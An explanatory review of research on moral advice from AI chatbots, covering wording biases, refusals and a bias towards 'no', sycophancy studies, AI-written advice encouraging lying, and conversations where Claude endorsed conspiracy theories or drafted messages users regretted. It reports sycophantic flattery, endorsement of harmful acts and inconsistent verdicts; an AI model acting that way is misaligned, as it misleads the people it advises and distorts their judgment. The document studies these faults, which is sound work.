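People who receive a recommendation without reasons may supply their own. The case for taking the $300 is mostly that it is $100 more, which is obvious without a chatbot. A recommendation to take it may prompt the seller to give that thought more weight, and the seller would then be responding to a reason the chatbot didn't state. The version without reasons made this easy because it repeated both prices. The group with absurd reasons read the same recommendation and moved the other way, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the talk of squirrels may have distracted them from the money. Researchers could test the explanation with a reason that readers are unlikely to think of, such as that people who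 back out of family deals often regret it years later. If stating such a reason still did not make the advice more persuasive, deference would be more likely.

Anchoring is another possibility. People's judgments tend to drift towards a value they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, so a recommendation might pull the slider towards one end. The absurd version is a good control for the simplest form of anchoring, because it named the same option and should have pulled judgments in the same direction. The bridge experiment had no such control.

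Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who answers a question, reads advice and then sees the same question again could reasonably conclude that they are supposed to reconsider. AdviceAI's earlier absurd advice provides a partial check, since participants trying to cooperate would probably have followed the useful advice more than the absurd advice, and they did not. The check is only partial because participants may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to reject absurd advice. The bridge experiment asked for only one judgment, which made its purpose less obvious, but it still showed everyone advice just before asking for that judgment.

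Finally, some people may change their answers when they see a question twice, even without advice. The second study can separate this from the effect of advice because it compared recommendations in opposite directions. In the third study, all the recommendations were egoistic and nobody judged the dilemma twice without one, so the two effects can't be separated. If people drifted seven points towards the uncle just from reconsidering, the absurd advice had no effect and the bare recommendation moved people by 14 points rather than seven. Landes and colleagues did not predict the apparent backlash against absurd reasons, and they advise caution about it.

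It would help to add a group that sees the same recommendation from a source that cannot know anything, such as a coin toss. If the coin toss changed judgments as much as the chatbot did, people would be reacting to any suggestion rather than deferring to the chatbot.

In the third study, participants mostly denied deferring to AdviceAI, saying that they would have given the same answer anyway and that its recommendation was not in itself a reason to change it. Many may have been right, since the average judgment stayed on the uncle's side of the scale whether or not the recommendation came with reasons. A seven-point shift in the average could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely.

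The experiments make it likely that a recommendation can change moral judgments without a stated argument. Enoch thinks people should defer to someone who is more likely to be right. If participants were deferring, it was not the kind of deference he defends, because an adviser that had just recommended interpretive dance influenced them as much as one that had been consistently helpful.

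## Faults in AI moral advice that readers may miss

People who follow a recommendation without weighing the reasons for it depend on the recommendation being good. It is hard to judge whether it is good, because a critic who calls advice bad may simply hold a different moral view. But most faults are faults under any moral view. The table gives an example of each kind of fault, using the case of the laptop promised to an uncle.

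| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent | The chatbot tells one seller to keep the promise and another, in the same position, to take the $300 |
| Based on a false fact | It says that a spoken agreement to sell something is never legally binding |
| Blind to a relevant consideration | The seller mentions that the uncle needs the laptop for a job that starts on Monday, and the reply ignores this |
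| One-sided | It treats the choice purely as a question of what benefits the seller |
| Wrong on almost any view | It suggests telling the uncle that someone stole the laptop |

One-sidedness is the most disputable of these faults, since a convinced egoist would say that only the seller's benefit matters. But most people would at least want to hear about the uncle's interests before setting them aside.

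The suggestion to lie is the only fault that is obvious from the reply itself. To notice the others, the seller would need to see what the chatbot told someone else, know some contract law, reread their own message or think of a view that the reply left out. The experiments described so far fit this. Readers rejected advice backed by fortune-telling squirrels, but in the policy discussions that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, people hardly noticed false claims, which chatbots still make.

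### One dilemma in two wordings

A chatbot can contradict itself when users word the same moral question differently. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One user might ask "Should I leave the call to help?" and another "Should I stay on the call rather than help?" A chatbot that answers "no" to both has told the first user to stay on the call and the second to leave it.

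One reply might point out that colleagues are relying on the user and the roommate can wait ten minutes, and the other that people matter more than meetings. Each is reasonable by itself, so neither user sees anything wrong. Asking again in the same words may not help, because the bias tends to persist across repeated answers. To notice it, a user would have to start a new conversation and ask the opposite question, which few people have reason to do.

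*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found both this bias towards "no" and a separate bias towards inaction. The roommate case shows how the two biases differ.

| Model's bias | "Should I leave the call?" | "Should I stay on the call?" | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards inaction | No | Yes | Stay, both times |
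| Towards "no" | No | No | Stay, then leave |

The researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with several groups of people. Some questions set a person's own interest against other people's, such as whether to quit a hated job that helps many people. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, changing the question from doing something to not doing it produced an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

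A preference for inaction is sometimes defensible. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and on that view an adviser should often recommend holding back. But Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so this defence covers only some of the cases. No moral view justifies giving two people opposite advice because one asked about leaving and the other about staying.

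Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to continue text did not show them, but the chatbot version showed them strongly. Raters could easily miss such a fault during preference training, because a rater who compares two answers to "Should I leave the call?", like the user who asks it, never sees how the model answers the opposite question. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of answer quality are not enough to detect these biases.

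The study did not test whether readers notice the inconsistency or how the advice affects them. Krügel and colleagues had shown that ChatGPT's contradictory trolley advice influenced people, but each participant saw only one side of it.

### What the bias towards "no" consists of

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Haonan Huang of Princeton University, argues that this bias combines several effects. A model that replies "no" to "Do you approve? Answer ONLY with yes or no" has rejected the proposal, used the word "no" and picked the option printed second. Any of these could explain the answer. Huang separated the effects by swapping "approve" for "oppose", printing "no" before "yes", and replacing the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. He ran about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models, most of them at several levels of reasoning. He measured each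 effect on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means it had no influence and −1 or 1 means it decided every answer.

For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the overall bias was −0.91, close to the maximum. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no detectable tendency to reject proposals.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased (−0.08) in the yes-or-no test. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", however, it favoured whichever verdict the question named (0.42), approving more when Huang asked whether it approved and opposing more when he asked whether it opposed. A bias towards the word "no" had presumably cancelled this out in the yes-or-no test. Huang got the figure of 0.42 by changing a single verb in the question. When he replaced the whole question with its opposite, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the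 figure fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and might have been zero.

Current models are still inconsistent, though the idea that they simply tend to answer "no" therefore needs correcting. Every model showed at least one such inconsistency at every level of reasoning. More reasoning usually reduced the largest inconsistencies, and all of them were small in Anthropic's Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting.

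Huang's most reassuring result is that models answering in their own words took a clear side 97.5% of the time, and their verdicts closely matched the ratings they gave each option separately (the median correlation was 0.87). But this test used only neutral questions, such as "What would you do?", that never named one of the options. A question like "Would it be wrong to leave the call?" does name one, and the test does not show whether models' prose answers to it would be equally stable.

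The labels on the options can affect a model's answer even more than yes/no wording does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a small Llama 2 model almost always chose B or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Small changes also shifted the preferences of the other models they tested. This affects research more than everyday use, because few people label their options when they ask a chatbot for advice. Some of the rigid preferences reported in studies of these driving dilemmas may have come from the format of the questions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists several other audits in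 which changing the order, wording, labels or point of view affected the results.

Advice can also vary when the question stays the same. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem and 1,000 times whether to push the person off the footbridge.

| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
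|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Lever, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

On the lever problem, o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, gave far more consistent advice than GPT-4o. That removes one fault but doesn't make the advice right, since o1-mini almost always recommended pulling the lever, which some people think is wrong. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o never recommended pushing, while o1-mini recommended it in about 60% of the cases where it didn't refuse to answer. The two models came out four months apart. As Pfeffer and colleagues point out, people trust the brand rather than a particular version, so an update can change the advice they get without their noticing.

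### Chatbots that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in advice by counting how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| Questions | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writer the community had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
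| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | Not measured | 47% |

The 87% figure is based on reading the article's "48%" gap between the models' higher rate and the human rate as percentage points. The last row includes a user who considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, which is wrong on almost any moral view.

These rates depend on which posts and replies the researchers counted. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community's verdict went against the writer, and it excludes any commenters who defended the writer. The rates in the other two rows leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts counted, so an endorsement rate of 47% means that about one in ten of all the replies endorsed the act, which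 is still a lot for acts such as forgery.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two studies, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, where the community had blamed the person who posted it, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In another study, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers had instructed a sycophantic version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". This version endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models do.

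| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Repair here meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The first row measures a moral judgment and the second an intention, so neither shows what people did afterwards. Both rows compare sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, and no group went without advice, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing.

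Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The imagined disputes are close to a direct test of whether readers notice bad moral advice, and participants preferred the bad advice. The result is harder to interpret for the real conflicts because nobody had established who was to blame, so some of those participants may have deserved the chatbot's support.

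Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no detectable difference to their judgments or intentions, nor did making its tone warmer or more machine-like. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies affect even users who recognise them as sycophantic. Participants who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more than others, so flattery may work best when it sounds impartial.

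Most of the 11 models were from GPT-4o's generation, and newer models may have different rates. Huang cites a 2026 paper on 45 models that has the phrase "generational reversal of sycophancy" in its title. But that paper used tag questions (the kind that end in "isn't it?"), and a model that has learned not to agree with those might still side with a user who tells a long story about an unreasonable roommate.

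### Whose values the advice reflects

A chatbot's advice can favour one set of values without arguing for it. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs* (2025), researchers gave 30 everyday tasks to six models and to 100 crowdworkers in the United States. When asked to put students into study groups, the crowdworkers and GPT-4o often spread the strongest students across the groups, while the other five models separated students by apparent ability. All six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on 21 of the 30 tasks, and there were significant differences among the models on 27.

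If a teacher asks an AI for study groups and it separates the students by ability, the teacher sees only a list of names. With no argument to examine, the teacher could easily adopt the list without realising that it depends on a judgement about fairness. Moral advice can also hide a judgement in the choice of which considerations to mention.

Some of the skew is cultural. A PsyPost article on whether AI stereotypes different groups' moral values notes that most of the text models learn from comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Oh and Demberg cite an analysis of Delphi, the Allen Institute's system for moral verdicts, which found that it favoured liberal Western views and put autonomy ahead of community and divinity. If the laptop seller's family would all be shamed by a broken promise to an elder, a chatbot that weighs only trust against $100 would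 miss most of what worries the seller, yet its reply would still look complete to someone from a different background.

Religion is a similar case. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Mobley and colleagues test whether models mention religion at all when someone asks an everyday ethical question on which a religious view could be useful. If a model left religion out, a believer would probably notice, but someone who had never considered the religious arguments would not, even though they might have found one convincing.

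The models in the study of everyday tasks and the Delphi system are all old, so this is weak evidence about the size of any skew in current models. None of this research asked readers whether they noticed a narrow set of values. The blind comparisons are unlikely to reveal such narrowness, since nearly all their raters lived in the English-speaking West and may share the outlook the models learned.

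### Questions a good adviser would ask

The laptop seller's sister would probably ask whether the uncle has already got rid of his old computer. The reply GPT-4o wrote for Landes and colleagues contained no questions and assured the seller that the uncle would understand.

Models of that period could think of such questions when told to. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, which used tidy published cases, the instructions told both models and people to list missing information, and four of the six models were better than ordinary people at identifying what would help. Chatbot users rarely give such an instruction, and without it a model may go straight to a verdict even if it could list useful questions. Kilov and colleagues found few studies that test whether models recognise when they need more information, so it is uncertain how often current models ask for it.

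Readers did notice a fault in the test that used their messier cases, which is one of the few where this happened. Raters preferred ordinary people's lists of what mattered to those of three models. (GPT-4o was not among the three, but the researchers had used it to rewrite the cases, which may have given it an advantage.) The raters compared two lists side by side and had to say which did this task better. This makes an omission much easier to spot, because the other list may contain the missing item. A chatbot user sees only one reply and has to think of the missing item without help.

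### Compared with friends and forums

People who don't ask a chatbot will often ask someone else, and other advisers have faults too. Friends take sides, forget details and answer before they have heard the whole story. Models might give better advice overall despite their faults. The evidence differs from one fault to another.

In the study by Cheung and colleagues, people were more consistent than any of the four AI models tested, as a change of wording affected their judgments less. The gap may have narrowed since, because those models are old and, in Huang's tests, the strongest effects of wording shrank when a model reasoned at length. In some models, though, much of the effect remained.

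People also resisted sycophancy better than the models did, but these people were crowdworkers and Reddit commenters, who lose nothing by telling a stranger they behaved badly, whereas a friend might lose the friendship. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often friends endorse each other's conduct. Their participants were influenced just as much when they believed a person had written the flattering reply, so a friend who always agrees may do as much damage in one conversation as a chatbot. A forum's majority can also be wrong, since its members hear only one side of the story, and the models may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the majority.

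Models seem to be best at pointing out considerations that people have overlooked, judging by their results on Kilov and colleagues' tidy cases and Zhu and Lazar's checklists. The seller's friends would probably list fewer considerations than a model, but they may know a fact about the uncle that matters more than anything on the model's list.

Some researchers also question whether removing a bias would improve advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that biases and rules of thumb work well for people in many situations, so developers should judge a bias by how well it works in practice. A lean towards inaction might pass that test, because a chatbot knows little about the user's life and wrongly staying in a job is usually easier to reverse than wrongly quitting. The same argument does not justify a model's advice changing with whether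 the user wrote "leave" or "stay", because such a model has no consistent policy that could work well.

A model's faults also reach far more people than a friend's. Pfeffer and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2024. One friend may be too forgiving and another too strict, so across many people their mistakes partly cancel out, but a popular model can shift the views of millions of users in the same direction. A model could therefore give better advice than the average friend and still distort the public's moral views more.

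## What people do after taking moral advice from an AI

Advice can change what people judge to be right without changing what they do, or the reverse. A participant loses nothing by moving a slider towards "sell to the uncle", but keeping the promise costs the seller $100. A seller might agree with a chatbot's case for honesty and still take the stranger's money when the rent is due. People can also follow an adviser's suggestion while still thinking it wrong.

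Most of the experiments described so far measured only judgments or intentions, such as willingness to apologise after flattering advice, though a few used real money.

### Advice to lie about a die

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of advice in a game where participants could earn more by lying. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each point was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, and one participant in ten, chosen at random, was paid. Nobody could check individual reports, but honest reports average about 3.5, so a higher group average indicates lying. The researchers cite evidence that people who cheat in this game are also more likely to dodge fares and miss work without a reason.

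The researchers paid one group of people to write advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model older than ChatGPT, on those texts to produce both kinds of advice. Some of the 1,817 participants learned whether a person or an AI had written their advice, others learned only that the two were equally likely, and a control group received no advice. The table shows the average report when participants did not know the source.

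| Advice | Written by the AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraged dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |

The control group's reported rolls averaged 3.98, which is 0.48 above the honest average and worth an extra 24p a person. After the AI's dishonest advice, reports averaged 4.59, an excess of 1.09 or about 55p, so the advice more than doubled what people overclaimed. If every liar had claimed a six, that average would mean that about 53% of reports were sixes. Only 32% were, so many people must have reported a low roll as a four or five.

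Honest advice had no detectable effect. Leib and colleagues suggest that people tempted to lie welcome a justification, which only dishonest advice provides. But honest advice also could change the average less, lowering it by at most 0.48, while dishonest advice could raise it by two. The confidence interval for the effect of the AI's honest advice runs from about -0.3 to 0.3, so the advice may have removed more than half of the lying or none of it.

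Telling participants that an AI wrote the dishonest advice made no detectable difference to their reports, which averaged 4.61. Judging by the confidence interval, disclosure removed at most about 40% of the advice's effect. Participants who did not know the source guessed it correctly half the time, no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because GPT-J had learned from the human texts and the researchers had screened out incoherent texts. The experiment shows that an AI imitating human advice can corrupt people about as much as the human advice does, but it did not test how a current chatbot would compare with a person.

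Participants' moral judgments changed less than their behavior. After the game, they rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate it is to report a higher number than the one rolled. Among those who knew the source of their advice, the average was 34 after dishonest advice and 26 after honest advice, so even those given dishonest advice mostly thought lying was inappropriate. People who thought lying was common and justifiable reported higher numbers, but once the researchers accounted for those two beliefs, ratings of appropriateness did not further predict what people reported. The dishonest advice may have worked mainly by making lying seem normal or excusable. However, participants gave their ratings after reporting their numbers, so some may have been defending what they had just done.

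### Giving to charity after a conversation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 by text, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person.

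Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. But there were no statistically significant differences in donations. On average, participants gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The study's title also says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is more definite than the data allow. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the effect of ChatGPT's advice, compared with no advice, between £10 less and £1 more, so a noticeable fall in giving is still possible. The comparison with the control group is also imperfect, because only participants with an adviser typed a provisional amount before deciding, and they may have stuck to it.

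If the advice had little effect, the most likely reason is that ChatGPT mostly went along with what users already planned to do. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both rarely challenged a plan outright. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble human advisers by accommodating each user's view. People can rate such an adviser very highly without changing what they do.

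The human advisers were also weak competition for ChatGPT. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525, and gave facts and reasons less often. Over a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human, but donations and most ratings showed the same pattern among those who did believe it.

These results are compatible with the experiment in which Claude raised donations, because Claude was trying to persuade people to give, whereas ChatGPT was instructed only to discuss the decision. Other evidence on giving is mixed. Maier and colleagues cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. They also cite a 2025 study in which many people said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice, but such reports cannot show what those people would have done without it.

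### Advice as an excuse

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether people are punished less for acting selfishly when an AI or another person advised them to. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice from a person or GPT-4 to choose either the selfish option or the generous one.

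The researchers then gave a representative sample of 633 Americans money and let them spend some of it to punish the decision-makers. They could spend up to 20 points, and each point took three from the decision-maker. They spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had chosen selfishly without advice. The table shows the averages for selfish choices made after advice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From the AI | From a person |
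|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| To be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Following selfish advice reduced the average fine by about a fifth, from about 65p to 52p, and ignoring generous advice increased it. The selfish option had paid £1.60 more than the generous one, so it remained profitable after the fine, with or without selfish advice.

The researchers had expected people to be more lenient towards someone who followed a human, because an AI seems less capable of intending anything and so less able to share the blame. Participants did hold human advisers slightly more responsible than the AI, at 38 versus 36 on a scale where 100 means the adviser is fully responsible. But they punished people equally whether they had followed a human or an AI. After selfish advice, the results allow for a difference in punishment of only about a third of a point either way.

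Following advice may excuse people less outside the experiment. The decision-makers had not asked for the advice, whereas a seller who tries three chatbots until one approves of breaking the promise might get little sympathy. The people who punished the decision-makers also never read the advice, so they could not judge whether following it was reasonable. The article mentions that courts fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI, which suggests that professionals cannot shift much of the blame to it.

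Bad moral advice can do harm even as a weak excuse, because someone who wants an excuse doesn't need to find the advice convincing. The seller can see that the chatbot has no information about the uncle and still use its approval to feel better about taking the money. Participants in the die experiment put most of the responsibility on themselves (an average of 28 on the same kind of scale), yet the dishonest advice still increased their lying. Teaching people to spot bad arguments would do little for someone who has already noticed the flaw and wants the excuse anyway.

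### Regret in real conversations

Experiments like these involve small sums and strangers. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to make value judgments or take actions that were not true to their values. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

They used Claude models to classify the conversations instead of reading each one. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgments, a severe rating meant that the user systematically handed moral judgment to Claude, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. For actions, it meant that the user handed over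 many decisions in different areas of life. Where the rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted following Claude's advice.

The rates below combine figures from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion | About 1 in 2,100 | About 1 in 6,000 |
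| Moderate potential | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 113 |
| Signs that distortion had happened | None found | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The last figure corresponds to about 270 conversations. In one group of about 50, people had sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", and some described arguments or rejection afterwards. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk, with about 8% showing at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions.

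These rates do not measure how often people act on bad moral advice. The researchers define distortion by the user's own values, so they would count a user whom Claude pressed into a kinder view that the user did not really hold, but not a selfish user who happily follows selfish advice. The filter for malicious users also removed many of the people most likely to do wrong with a chatbot's help.

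Much of the relevant conduct also happens after the conversations end. Someone who regrets sending a message may never return to say so, and someone who has gradually taken on a chatbot's values may not notice. The researchers therefore think their figures are probably lower bounds. But false alarms by the classifier would inflate the figures, and even a few matter when events are this rare. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, more than half of the 0.018% would be errors. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one severity level, but that standard counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

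There is also no comparison with people who did not consult Claude. Someone who sent a cold message drafted by a chatbot might have sent an angrier one alone and regretted it more. And regret doesn't prove the advice was bad, since even an honest confession can go badly.

Users' ratings add a reason to distrust approval given during a conversation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had made a value judgment or taken an action untrue to their values. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see these exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards. The difference arises partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify the second group, and people who regret something seldom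 praise it. It still illustrates why a rating collected before anyone has acted can fail to reflect the harm.

### Individual cases of harm

*Who's in Charge?* cites research from 2025 that links long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs and, for some people, serious harm afterwards. In the paper's own data, some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and then appeared to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. These cases mainly concern false beliefs about the world, not moral advice, but a person who wrongly believes that a relative is spying on them may also treat that relative badly.

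A transcript can show that a chatbot gave terrible advice, which is reason enough for its developer to fix the chatbot, but it can't show that the advice caused what happened next. People often turn to chatbots because they are already in trouble, and about one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, so some will come to harm soon after a conversation regardless of what was said. Cases that end badly also attract more attention than cases in which a chatbot helped someone avoid a quarrel. Estimating a chatbot's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use one, or who used one that responded differently.

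### Losing moral skill through disuse

Advice from an AI could also harm people gradually, even if each reply were good. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that moral skill depends on practice, and that people may lose it if technology handles the situations in which they would have practised. She calls this moral deskilling, but she also accepts that technology could help people become more skilled. A seller who asks a chatbot about every awkward promise might become worse at noticing that someone is counting on them. That would matter most when there is no time to ask the chatbot, such as when that person phones and wants an answer.

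Losing a skill isn't always worth worrying about. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. On its account, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, to recognise what matters to them or to act on it. Moral judgment seems to be such a skill. Someone who no longer notices that an uncle is hurt won't mention it to a chatbot, which has only the user's description to work from, so the advice will be worse too.

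The argument is plausible, but none of the research described here has measured moral deskilling. About one in 2,500 of the Claude conversations showed severe reliance or dependency, but needing a chatbot to get through the day is different from having lost moral skill, and some of these people may have struggled beforehand. A chatbot might also improve people's moral skill if it keeps pointing out considerations they have missed and they learn to look for them, as they might with a good friend or teacher.

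Testing this would take months. Researchers could randomly assign some people to consult a chatbot about their everyday dilemmas and others to work through theirs alone, then give both groups new cases without help. They should measure what people notice in a messy case rather than which verdict they reach. Lyu and colleagues tested people without help two weeks after they had talked to GPT-4o, but measured only how far their judgments leaned towards duties or consequences, which can change without people becoming better or worse at moral reasoning.

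### Many people with one adviser

If millions of people consult the same chatbot, their moral views might become more alike. Suppose the public splits evenly over whether the seller may take the $300, and one person in five then adopts the chatbot's view. The other four-fifths still split evenly, so the overall split becomes 60 to 40 in favor of the chatbot's view.

If people who consult the same chatbot come to agree, that is welcome when the chatbot is right. When it is wrong, their shared mistake becomes harder to correct, because fewer people hold the view that would expose it. For example, if they all took its answer about a promise, there may be no one who disagrees and can compare reasons with them.

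Krügel and colleagues, among others, found that advice can shift moral judgments, and some models give nearly the same verdict every time they are asked the same question. But the argument also depends on the chatbot pushing different users in the same direction, and the donation experiment suggests that it may not. ChatGPT gave everything to charity when the researchers asked it alone, but suggested much smaller and more varied amounts to users, whose plans it usually endorsed. If a chatbot endorses both a generous person's plan to give and a selfish person's plan to keep the money, each becomes more settled in their original view, which would preserve their disagreement and perhaps deepen it.

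People who consult the same chatbot could come to agree on moral questions they had never thought about, while holding the views they already had more firmly. Most advice experiments compare average judgments, which cannot show either effect. Researchers would have to measure how widely moral views vary among people who regularly consult the same chatbot and among similar people who don't, and whether the difference between the groups grows over time. No one has done this yet, so both effects remain predictions drawn from short experiments.

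## Ways to keep people judging the advice for themselves

A chatbot could advise millions of people without pulling them all towards one moral view if it applied each person's own principles. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed such a system in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*.

Giubilini and Savulescu think that in many moral failures, people fall short of their own standards. They lack the facts, let bias override principles they sincerely hold, or know what to do and fail to do it. In one example, a person wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up, so they guess and often get it wrong.

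Their adviser would start from the user's principles, which the user could state directly or reveal by answering questions about particular cases. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those principles. All its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion and never contradicts itself. Unlike Firth's observer, which would give everyone the same answer, the adviser would give answers that depended on each user's principles.

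Such an adviser could also expose inconsistency. It might tell someone who claims to be a strict utilitarian that they should give most of their income to charity. They could then give more, settle for a milder version of the advice, or conclude that they are not a utilitarian. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for this process of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

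Chatbots can already supply facts and point out overlooked considerations, but their advice can change with the wording of a question, so they are less consistent than Giubilini and Savulescu hoped.

### What the adviser might take away

Landes (who also led the laptop studies), Voinea and Uszkai object in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that this adviser helps only people whose values are already good. A seller who enters selfish principles will get efficient selfish advice. Giubilini and Savulescu foresaw the problem and suggested that moral experts install filters, for example against advice to kill or steal. But those two filters would still allow advice to tell the uncle that someone stole the laptop.

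Giubilini and Savulescu also expect surprising advice to make people rethink their values. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai doubt this, because people tend to think their own values are better than everyone else's and may feel that they finished their moral work when they set up the system. Both sides are predicting how people would behave. A utilitarian told to give away most of their income probably would think again, but most advice is less surprising.

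People also don't always know what their principles are. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that the values a person identifies with often change and often go unrecognised. The laptop seller may have had no view on how much a promise is worth until the stranger offered $300. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, makes the related criticism that systems that reason from fixed rules need somebody to decide in advance which principle wins when two conflict. For a seller who believes in keeping promises and also in looking after their own finances, the decision depends entirely on that ranking.

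Richter also argues that people need resistance to develop critical judgment, such as the occasional disapproval of good friends and teachers, which a flattering chatbot doesn't provide. This argument, the philosophers' objections to moral deference and the fear of deskilling together make a serious case against relying on such an adviser. But some people do learn from machines. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite a study in which professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI programs play. Go players, however, find out who won and can tell whether a borrowed idea worked, and the seller has no such result to check.

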